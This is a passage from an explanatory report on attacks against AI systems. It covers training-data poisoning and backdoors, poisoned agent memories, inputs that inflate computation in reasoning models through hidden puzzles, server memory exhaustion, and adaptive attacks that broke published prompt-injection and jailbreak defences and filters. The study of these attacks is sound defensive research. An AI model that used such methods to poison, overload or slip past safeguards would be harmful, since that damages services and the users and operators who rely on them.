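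Some attacks that use little poisoned data do make language models produce useless output. The 250 documents, for instance, made a model write gibberish, but only after the trigger appeared. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which used 0.1% poisoned data, found that models with a similar backdoor were indistinguishable from clean ones without the trigger.

Fine-tuning is more exposed because its datasets are much smaller. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), one poisoned example, costing less than $1, was enough to make fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o models produce excessively long, repetitive output. The attacker had to get that example into the customer's fine-tuning data, and the attack damaged only the customer's version of the model, not OpenAI's original.

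### Most deployed models are not learning

These attacks only work if the algorithm trains on the attacker's data, and most deployed models have fixed weights. A flood of hostile pictures may slow the drone's recogniser by using up its computing time, but it can't disrupt learning, because the recogniser doesn't learn in flight.

If the owner saves those pictures to train the next version, they still have to pass whatever selection, labelling and testing the owner does first. The current version keeps working in the meantime.

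### Systems that keep learning in use

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a learning system ruined by its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

Tay is weaker evidence than it seems. Users produced some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat what they had written, which doesn't require learning. Microsoft has not published enough detail to show how much of the rest came from changes to the model. Tay also kept writing fluent posts until Microsoft switched it off, so users had influenced what it wrote without stopping it.

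In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how further training on social media affects a language model. They continued training Llama 3 8B Instruct on different mixtures of junk tweets, which were short and very popular, and comparison tweets, which were long and had no likes, replies or shares.

The researchers then gave the model school science questions and let it reason before answering. It got 72.1% right after training on comparison tweets alone, 71.2% with 20% junk, 69.3% with 50% and 57.2% with only junk. When they defined junk by its content instead, the model got 76.6% right without junk, 77.6% with 80% junk and 67.7% with only junk. Further training on clean data repaired only part of the damage. But these were ordinary tweets, and an attacker could design more harmful ones.

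The model had scored 77.2% before any of this training, so its score fell about five points even after training on the long comparison tweets. One possible cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites what a model learned earlier. The training program only reduces the loss on the current examples and does nothing to protect older skills.

A model with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the old task needs a weight of 2, the new task needs −1, and each training step moves the weight 10% of the way towards the value that suits the current example. After 50 steps on the new task alone, the weight is

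−1 + 3 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ −0.98

and the model has practically lost the old task. A real network has enough weights to handle many tasks at once, but usually only if training keeps including examples of all of them.

Accurate data are normally harmless, but they can make a system forget what it learned earlier. If a recogniser trained continually on the latest footage, and the enemy drove only lorries past the cameras for a month, it might get worse at recognising tanks even though every picture was genuine and correctly labelled. The owner can largely prevent this by mixing older examples into each round of training, a method called replay.

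### Agents with poisoned memories

An AI agent can also change through use, without any training. Many agents save notes from earlier tasks in a file or database, then search it when a new task begins and add the relevant notes to the context window. *MemForm* (2026) describes how an attacker can influence what such an agent remembers without modifying the model's weights, for example through the web pages or tool outputs the agent reads.

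A false note planted by an attacker can remain after the conversation ends. The search looks for notes that resemble the current task and, according to *The Price of Safety* (2026), never checks whether their source is trustworthy.

Early studies reported very high success rates. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites one in which attackers got their notes into memory over 95% of the time and reached their goal over 70% of the time on most datasets, but points out that the tests largely used idealised conditions. The problem was still serious in a later study, *MemPoison* (2026), where poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of undefended agents' answers towards what the attacker wanted. The same agents got 91% to 97% of tasks right with clean memories. Notes that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than notes from the user.

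Adding more notes doesn't seem to help the attacker much here, because a note has no effect until the system retrieves it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often an agent's memory system retrieved poisoned notes about preferred behaviour. The rate was 90% to 95% when the user's question was closely related to the note, but only 3% to 8% when it was distantly related. Thousands of irrelevant notes would therefore mostly go unused. An attacker who knew the topic might do better with a few notes that match it closely enough to be retrieved instead of the real ones.

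*Membrane* (2026) tested a memory that learns from feedback which requests a chatbot should refuse. With 20% of the data poisoned, the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The poison made the system a little less useful but didn't stop it from working. The memory's search retrieved poisoned entries at most 7.5% of the time, and a separate check removed at least a third of those.

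Filters that look for hostile commands can miss a false memory because it may not contain a command. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked to look for prompt injection, caught 85% of planted notes that gave instructions but 6% of those that only described something.

### Models trained on the output of other models

AI systems themselves may be filling the internet with bad training data. If each new model trains only on text written by the previous one, quality can fall with each generation, and rare material disappears first. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

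Suppose a certain fact appears in one of every thousand texts, and a model writes 1,000 texts with the same frequencies. The chance that the fact appears in none of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the next model trains only on those texts, it can't learn the missing fact, and neither can the models after it. Each generation loses other rare facts and phrases in the same way, and the text becomes more uniform.

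Ru and colleagues note that longer training on synthetic text typically makes a model worse, whereas the models in their experiments with random tokens kept improving despite the noise.

The usual reply is that collapse depends on developers throwing away the real data. If they keep the original texts and add synthetic ones, the rare fact remains in every later training set. It will make up a smaller share of the data, and developers may have to give the real texts more weight, but it can't disappear by chance. An attacker can't delete the copies of older text that developers already have, so publishing huge amounts of machine-written text would mainly spoil new data and make it harder to sort.

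### Limiting the damage

An owner who has to use outsiders' data can limit how much each person contributes. Suppose 10,000 honest users provide 100 examples each, and one attacker sends half a million. Without a limit, the attacker supplies a third of the data. With a limit of 100 per user, the attacker's share is about 0.01%, and reaching the Kearns–Li threshold of 9.1% would take 1,000 fake accounts. The protection this gives depends on how well the owner can spot fake accounts.

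Robust statistics can reduce the effect of poisoned data that gets into the training set. Sever, a method that Lu and colleagues tested, removes the training examples with the most unusual influence on the weights. With 3% poison, it reduced the small convolutional network's loss of accuracy from 9.6 points to 5.6. The reduction was proportionally much smaller for logistic regression with 10% poison, from 63.8 points to 59.8.

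Researchers also tested a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. Each added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 700 models vote "tank" and 500 vote "lorry", fewer than 100 poisoned examples can't change the result. But each model learns from very little data. With 1,200 parts, the convolutional network's accuracy without any poison fell from 99.1% to 95.5%.

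A held-out test checks whether new training data does harm by measuring performance on data kept apart from training. Nelson and colleagues trained small copies of the spam filter with and without each incoming message, then compared how well the copies sorted 50 other messages. In a small trial, the test caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the focused attack, because that attack only makes the filter mishandle a future message that isn't in the test set.

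If a bad update gets through anyway, the owner can roll back to an earlier copy of the weights. A flood that ruins accuracy is easy to notice, so the outage may last only as long as it takes to load the old copy. Slow poisoning is more dangerous because it may have affected several saved versions by the time anyone notices, and the owner then needs trusted test data to find the last good one. The owner can also repair an agent's memory if every note records its source, by deleting everything that came from the attacker and keeping the rest.

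## Can overloading inputs or memory stop a running system?

Even when an AI system isn't learning, an attacker can often stop it for a while by giving it more work than it can handle. The overload uses up the computing time, memory or energy that inference needs, but doesn't change the weights.

### Many requests or expensive ones

The crudest method is to send a huge number of ordinary requests, as attackers have done to websites for decades. A rush of honest users can have the same effect. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose launch drew so much traffic that it used up the available computing power and disrupted the service. (They cite only a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so the details are uncertain.)

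How busy a service is depends on two things:

requests in progress = requests per second × seconds of work per request

Suppose a service can work on 100 requests at once and a normal request takes two seconds. An attacker would need to send 50 normal requests a second to occupy it completely. If each request took 60 seconds, fewer than two a second would be enough. The second attack is asymmetric, because requests that take little effort to send create a lot of work for the service. It is also harder to stop by limiting the number of requests.

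### Sponge examples

A *sponge input* is made to consume as much computing time, energy or memory as possible. The idea comes from *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which points out that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work.

A typo can make a language model do more work by increasing the number of tokens the model splits the text into. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but with one letter mistyped it becomes seven. Reading more tokens takes more computation, and a translation model also has to run once for every token it writes.

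The other reason is that many networks turn every negative intermediate value into zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. If 60% of the values are normally zero, such a chip does only 40% of the multiplications. An input that leaves no zeros makes it do all of them, which is 2.5 times as many and the most this method can add. That limit may be why the researchers found a much weaker effect on image models, whose work otherwise depends little on what the picture shows.

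On language models, sponge inputs often increased both energy use and delay by a factor of 30. The largest slowdown was in Microsoft's Azure translation service, where a 50-character input raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds. The team had no access to that model's weights, so they used a genetic algorithm, which tries many inputs, keeps those that take longest and makes new variations of them. In some laboratory tests, the chips overheated and automatically slowed down, and a few times the software that controls the GPU crashed.

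Shumailov and colleagues assumed they could send unlimited requests, which commercial services rarely allow today. Their original tricks are also dated. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them relied on a part of translation models that today's chatbots lack, and that modern ways of splitting text cope better with typing errors. But research on sponge inputs has continued on other kinds of model. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), for example, studies networks that communicate in brief pulses, like nerve cells.

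### Making a reasoning model work for longer

A chatbot runs its whole network once for each token it writes, so an answer ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much computation. Reasoning models are especially exposed to overloading because they write intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before answering, and the number of steps depends on the problem.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *OverThink* with a form of prompt injection. They hid an unrelated puzzle in a web page or document that an AI application would read while answering someone's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the question correctly, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

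A sudoku worked better than problems that people find harder. Three reasoning models used an average of about 21,000 tokens on it, but only 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,500 on quantum physics. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a model reasons longest when a task has many small steps that it can check, because each failed check makes it try again.

Kumar and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. The reported increases in reasoning tokens for a whole set of questions ranged from about 12-fold to 46-fold. When asked in what year the first human landed on Mars, one model normally used 384 reasoning tokens to say that nobody had, but it used 10,624 when a puzzle was hidden in the accompanying article. Kumar and colleagues give the price of GPT-5.5 Pro as $270 per million output tokens. At that price, the increase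 would raise the cost of answering the question from about 10 cents to $2.87. The company running the application would usually pay, because most of its users have free accounts or fixed subscriptions. The attack may therefore strain the company's budget well before it causes an outage.

ThinkTrap searches for short prompts that make a model write for as long as its settings allow. The attacker sends 20-token prompts and uses only the length of each answer to adjust the next ones. Li and colleagues tested eight models and counted an attack as successful if the answer reached 4,096 tokens. The attack needed a search budget of 10,000 tokens for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and no more than 100,000 for the others. The search cost about two cents for DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for an OpenAI model.

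The team then attacked their own server, which ran a model with 8 billion weights on four older graphics cards. They sent ten prompts a minute, a rate that many services would allow. Each prompt took about four minutes to process, so every minute added about 40 minutes of work. After eight minutes and 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. The server was small and ran basic software, and the researchers did not try to overload any commercial service.

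A third method is to give the model a defective question. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) split mathematical word problems into facts and a final question, then used a genetic algorithm to delete facts, swap them between problems or attach the wrong question. Reasoning models tend to repeat themselves on such problems instead of responding that no answer exists. With about 60 queries per model, the researchers got DeepSeek-R1 to produce an answer 26.1 times as long as its longest answer to the original problems.

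Results varied widely between models, though. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, average output length rose almost 18-fold for DeepSeek-R1 but only from 455 to 594 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much newer models have since replaced all four tested, and a model that has learned to reject nonsensical questions would largely avoid the problem.

### Filling the server's memory

Long texts also take up memory. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, a language model stores two sets of numbers for every token it has read or written, called keys and values. Each layer of the network keeps its own keys and values, divided among several parts called heads. The memory needed for one token is

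2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Take a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, and two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A request of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, then needs almost 33 GB. A server with 320 GB left after loading the weights can hold nine such requests at once, and the tenth has to wait. The same memory could hold more than 970 requests of 1,000 tokens.

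A waiting request can also block the ones behind it. Suppose 20 GB of memory is free and the next request needs 33 GB. A server that strictly follows the order of arrival will keep every later request waiting, even one that needs only a third of a gigabyte.

Wang, Fan and colleagues attacked this part of the system in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (February 2026), using vLLM, a popular free program for running language models on a server. They first checked whether long answers alone would delay other users. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were hostile, honest users waited at most 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers. Modern serving software starts a new request as soon as any other finishes, so a very long answer occupies one place without holding up the rest.

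The "Fill and Squeeze" attack first fills the shared memory with requests that produce long answers. It then adds just enough work to keep the memory full. The server has to interrupt requests it has already started and either move their keys and values elsewhere or recalculate them later. It spends much of its time on this instead of producing answers.

The table gives the average wait for the first token on a server with one GPU. The older attack, ExtendAttack, also makes models reason for longer, but sends its requests at fixed intervals.

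| Model | No attack | Older attack | Fill and Squeeze, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s |

The increase for Gemma was 742-fold, enough to make a chatbot useless to most people, and each run cost the attacker less than a dollar. On the DeepSeek model, however, the older attack did more damage than plain-text Fill and Squeeze, which doesn't fit well with the claim that attacks on answer length are largely ineffective. Long answers seem to do little harm to other users until they fill the memory, after which they can do a lot.

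The server used default settings, with no limit on how much memory one customer could occupy. Wang, Fan and colleagues do not claim the attack would work against a service with strict quotas.

### Running out of memory and losing control of it

A server that runs out of memory slows down, rejects requests or crashes. A memory-safety bug is much more dangerous. It lets a program write data outside the memory it has set aside for that data, which may overwrite something that controls what the program does next. An attacker who chooses the data carefully may be able to run their own code on the server.

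In November 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed a bug of this kind, CVE-2025-62164. Some vLLM servers accept text that users have already converted into the numbers a model works with. vLLM did not check these numbers carefully enough when loading them, so malformed data could make it write outside the memory set aside for them. This could crash the server and potentially let the sender run code on it, which would allow them to copy or replace the model's weights.

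The developers fixed the bug in version 0.11.1. Wang, Fan and colleagues' attack worked on version 0.11.2, which already had the fix. An update can remove a programming error, but the server will still have limited memory.

### Filling the context window

An attacker may also try to bury a model's instructions under a large amount of text. This doesn't stop the server, but it may make the model's answers worse.

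Part of the reason is a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The shares of influence add up to 1. If one important token gets a relevance score of 8 and N other tokens each get 0, its share is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + N)

The important token has 75% of the influence when there are 1,000 other tokens, but 3% when there are 100,000. Real models combine many such calculations and learn to give important tokens much higher scores, so their performance falls far less steeply than this.

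Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025), including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on tasks as simple as copying a list of repeated words. Chroma's product helps developers keep inputs short, so the company had an interest in this result. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more reliable.

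Long inputs can also make a model less likely to follow its instructions. Anthropic reported in 2024 that hundreds of invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests could lead a model to comply with a real harmful request. This worked better with more examples. The content of the extra text therefore matters as well as its length.

If the text doesn't fit in the window, the surrounding software has to reject it, shorten it or cut something out. Cutting the oldest text is risky because the user's instructions often come first. For example, if an analyst asks for a warning about any mention of a bridge and then adds fifty long documents, the software may drop the request, and the analyst may get no warning. The software can prevent this by always keeping the instructions and refusing documents that leave no room for them.

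A model's own output also takes up space in its context window. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used prompts of three to seven tokens to make Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, write an average of 1.39 times as much text as its context window holds. A second program, which learned to write such prompts by trial and error, raised the average to 2.7 times. In 46% of that program's trials, Phi-3 stopped only because it reached the researchers' limit.

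### Late answers from cameras and lidar

A chatbot that takes ten seconds longer to answer is annoying, but recognition software on a moving vehicle may give the right answer too late to be useful. If the software takes a tenth of a second to report a pedestrian, a car moving at 108 km/h travels three metres before the report arrives. If it takes a full second, the car travels 30 metres.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, includes attacks designed specifically for object detectors. Many of them exploit a clean-up step. A detector usually proposes a lot of overlapping boxes for each object, then compares them and removes the duplicates. With n boxes, the number of pairs to compare can be as high as

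n(n − 1) / 2

A detector that compares every pair of boxes makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and almost 50 million for 10,000. An attacker therefore designs a pattern that makes the detector propose thousands of boxes for objects that don't exist. A related attack adds false objects for the vehicle to track from frame to frame.

Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that slows the processing of lidar data. They also describe an attack on vehicles that share what they detect, in which a hostile participant could send data that overload the clean-up step in another vehicle.

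It is unclear how well these attacks would work on the road, given how often the road-sign attacks failed against commercial cars. Engineers can limit the damage by having the system process at most a few hundred boxes, or reuse the previous result when a new one is late. But the limit could make the vehicle miss a real person in a crowd, and an old result is less accurate if something has moved.

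### What protection costs honest users

Capping the length of answers is the simplest way to protect a language model. Li and colleagues tried several caps on their four-card server. A cap of 1,024 tokens did almost nothing, and the server still slowed down considerably at 256. It remained stable at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is too short for many uses. A larger server could allow longer answers, but any cap low enough to stop an attack may also cut off someone's computer program or mathematical proof. If the model reaches the cap during its hidden reasoning, the user may pay for an empty answer.

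Timeouts have a similar drawback. A server that stops every request after 60 seconds prevents any request from running for an hour, but it also throws away the work on a legitimate request that needed 61 seconds.

A less drastic option is to make requests take turns. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that let each request produce up to 1,024 tokens before going to the back of the queue. This kept a larger server running under the ThinkTrap attack, but people who needed long answers had to wait through repeated interruptions. Several attackers working together could also still make the queue very long.

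Quotas limit how much each customer can use. An attacker can get around a per-account quota by opening more accounts, so Wang, Fan and colleagues recommend limiting the memory available to each person or organisation rather than each account. The owner must then identify its customers, which makes anonymous use difficult. A university whose students share one contract could also reach its limit on a busy day through legitimate use.

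Filters are meant to reject requests that need heavy computation before the model starts on them. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks: comparing the request with known attacks, searching it for known attack phrases and having a second language model review it. This filter made no mistakes on one set of fluently written attacks, whereas a filter that looked for unnatural text did badly. The first two checks took 97 and 63 milliseconds, and the third took 1.6 seconds. The filter can reject an attack at the first check, but a legitimate request has to pass all three, which adds about 1.8 seconds if they run one after another. Making the first check stricter would save time but could block legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

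Isolation and spare capacity affect honest users least while they are using the system, but both cost money. If each customer has separate GPUs, a flood from one can't fill another's memory, but those GPUs sit idle whenever their customer isn't using them. In tests of the Fill and Squeeze attack, going from two GPUs to four shortened the waits considerably, and eight made the attack ineffective. However, the researchers kept the attack at the same strength throughout, and a richer attacker could have increased it.

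A military network can apply much stricter limits, since it has a known list of users and doesn't need to serve the public. An air gap also blocks requests from the internet, but it doesn't block inputs that take a lot of computation to process and arrive through captured documents or a drone's camera.

### When the load stops

Service normally returns once the extra work stops arriving, though not always immediately. Suppose a server can handle 50 requests a second, usually gets 40, and gets 90 during a ten-minute flood. The queue grows by 40 requests a second and reaches 24,000. After the flood, it shrinks by only ten requests a second, so the server needs another 40 minutes to catch up. If the server discards requests whose senders have given up, it recovers much sooner. A server that has crashed must restart and reload the model's weights.

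A model restarted after an overload loads the same weights as before. To make a model permanently slower, an attacker has to change the model itself. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) did this in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* by interfering with training, so that every later input used more energy. Zhang and colleagues mention another method, flipping bits in the stored weights. Overheating could also shorten the life of the hardware. Shumailov and colleagues cite an estimate that components fail twice as often when they run 15°C hotter.

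Otherwise, the attacker has to keep the load up for as long as the outage is meant to last. Some proposals for stopping a dangerous AI therefore rely on programs that copy themselves and keep consuming computing power without human help. A short outage may be enough to stop a drone. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers its last 100 metres in four seconds, so it can miss its target if its recogniser freezes for five seconds, even though the recogniser's weights are undamaged.

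## Why has no defence been complete?

The third premise of the popular argument is that no defence is complete. The best evidence for it comes from work on deceptive inputs, where for about a decade researchers have published defences and others have broken them.

### The record from 2017 to 2020

By 2017, several teams had given up on making models classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One was a handwritten-digit classifier that had an eleventh possible answer, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about the detector.

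Carlini and Wagner then attacked the network and its detector together. Their program looked for the altered picture x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

The first term measures how far x′ is from the original picture x. The second term, ℓ, stays large until the system gives the wrong digit the attacker wants, so the answer "adversarial" counts as a failure for the attacker. The constant c balances the two terms. This attack succeeded every time, and its changes were only about 10% larger than those needed against the undefended network. When attacks were tailored to the detectors, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

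Testing a defence only against older attacks shows only that it stops those attacks, which the next attacker has no reason to use. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the specific defence being tested, have therefore become the standard test.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient an attacker follows. A defence might, for example, round every pixel to the nearest tenth before the picture reaches the model. Changing a pixel from 0.512 to 0.513 then makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to change the pixel. However, the right larger change would still fool the model.

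The researchers found that change by keeping the rounding when they calculated the model's answer but leaving it out when they calculated the gradient. A rounded picture is almost the same as the original, so this gives nearly the right direction. Some other defences altered the picture at random, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random versions. They beat six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

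By 2020, nearly all inventors of new defences were running adaptive attacks on them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and still reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its inventors had claimed. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the inventors', but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so attackers had to study each defence first.

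Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry behind this record. An attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, but a defender has to show that none exists, which no number of failed attacks can prove.

### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers working on language models then repeated many of the old mistakes. They mostly tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection on fixed lists of known attacks, and often reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a preprint by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve of these defences with adaptive attacks.

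| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | About 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
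| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Beaten in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

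The team used four families of attack, all of which repeat a loop in which the attacker proposes text, scores how well it worked, and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. In the gradient family, a program uses the gradient to decide which tokens to swap. In the reinforcement-learning family, an attacking language model is trained with higher rewards for text that gets further. In the search family, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries to the target. In the fourth family, people wrote the attacks, with more than 500 taking part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence, so they didn't try all four families on all twelve defences.

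Success rates depended on the model as well as the defence. Without any defence, the search attack succeeded in 100% of cases against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the rate to 47% and PIGuard to 49%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that defences based on prompts, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness to the model underneath. The drop from 75% to 47% doesn't fit that conclusion well, though results varied a lot between runs and the team ran each search only once. They expect an attacker with a larger budget would also do well against GPT-5 Mini.

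PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors, but it cut the share of normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Skilled people are still better at this than the program was, but by less than the difference between 100% and 69%.

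The study was meant to test whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The attackers had plenty of computing power, their search program had access to the suspicion score each detector gave its text, and nobody blocked an account after the first hundred failures. A real attacker would often have fewer of these advantages.

### Why retries favour the attacker

Even a very low success rate can be enough if the attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

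1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 0.1% chance per try, 1,000 tries give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In one of the competition's challenges, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.4% did when MELON protected it. MELON stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But at 0.4% per try, 250 tries give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and a few hundred competitors can make that many.

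Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, but a thousand versions of one flawed attack may all fail for the same reason. Defenders can also block attackers they catch, which lowers the attackers' chances, as it does with break-ins.

Another option is to use several defences in a row. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks, and they fail independently, only 0.1% get through. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence for a chatbot that looks up documents before answering. The first layer screened new documents, the second ranked retrieved documents by trustworthiness, and the third compared answers from three language models. Together, the layers cut the success rate of a known poisoning attack from 79% to 1%.

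Mohanty and colleagues then changed only the formatting of the false documents, and all 500 they tested got past the first layer. The full system now gave the attacker's answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a system with no defence. The other two layers didn't help because they relied on the same poisoned documents. When those documents dominated, all three language models gave the same wrong answer. Mohanty and colleagues think it would be better to answer from each document separately and then combine the answers, so that one false document can't influence how a model reads the others.

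### Concentration in high dimensions

After so many failures, some researchers asked whether a complete defence is impossible. They have proved several theorems, but each depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

One group of theorems comes from geometry. A picture with n pixels is a point in a space with n dimensions. About 17% of an ordinary globe's surface lies within ten degrees of the equator, but on a sphere with thousands of dimensions, almost all of it does. If a model's boundary between "tank" and "not tank" divides such a sphere in half, nearly every picture is close to the boundary, and a small change can push it across. Moving or bending the boundary doesn't help, because the equator is already the dividing line with the fewest points nearby.

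This effect is called concentration of measure. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used it to limit the share of pictures in a class that a model can classify both correctly and safely:

safe share ≤ V × 0.63 × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

Here ε is the size of the permitted change on a sphere of radius 1, and the model must assign the class to at most half of the sphere. V, which measures how tightly the class is packed, is 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over the whole sphere and larger if they cluster. With V = 1 and ε = 0.1, at most 38% of pictures are safe when n is 101, and at most 0.4% when n is 1,001.

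The formula may not set a useful limit for real images, because V may be enormous. Almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, so real pictures of tanks occupy a tiny part of the space. If V were 1,000 in the second case, the formula would limit the safe share to about 420%, which is no limit, since a share cannot exceed 100%. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that how the data are distributed matters more than the number of dimensions, and they give an example of images for which more dimensions do not reduce robustness. Their result for ordinary pixel values is also weak when the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, which is the usual rule in tests.

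*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a related group of proofs, which assume that a model already gets some inputs wrong and show that most other inputs lie close to one of those. The proofs would not apply to a model with no errors, but nobody has built one for a realistic task. According to *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), how concentrated the data in a particular problem are limits how robust any model for that problem can be. The limit for real systems therefore depends on how concentrated real data are, which cannot be derived from the theorems.

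In a peer-reviewed ICLR 2019 paper, Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples exist under their assumptions, but an attacker still has to find them.

### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), also a peer-reviewed ICLR paper, describes a classification problem in which no model can be both very accurate and very robust. One strong feature agrees with the right label 95% of the time, and small changes to the input can't reverse it. There are also many weak features, each only weakly related to the label. Together they almost always give the right label, but an attacker can reverse all of them with a small change to the input.

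A model that wants the last few points of accuracy has to use the weak features, and then the attacker can turn them against it. If the model's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

0.95/0.05 × δ = 19δ

A model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is right 99.9% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 1.9% of the time under attack.

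But a model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker. The owner can therefore have a robust model by giving up about five points of accuracy, which may be more acceptable for a weapon than for a photo album. The limit also disappears if the strong feature is always right. People recognise ordinary objects accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes to the pixels, so many practical problems probably contain strong features that are almost always right, even if today's models don't rely on them.

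Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a training method. They split a model's error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to a boundary for an attacker to change the answer. If a model gets 10% of pictures wrong and an attacker can flip another 30%, its error under attack is 40%. A method called TRADES lets the owner choose how much weight to give ordinary mistakes and boundary error during training. It won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries.

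### The limits of filtering

A filter in front of a language model is easy to add and doesn't require changing the model. The preprint *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter can work.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that can be locked quickly but takes a long time to open. Opening the usual version requires a long chain of multiplications in which each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed this up. Suppose a puzzle takes ten seconds to open, the filter can spend one second on each prompt, and the language model can spend a minute. An attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The filter can't tell this prompt from a harmless one, but the model can open the puzzle and follow the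 request.

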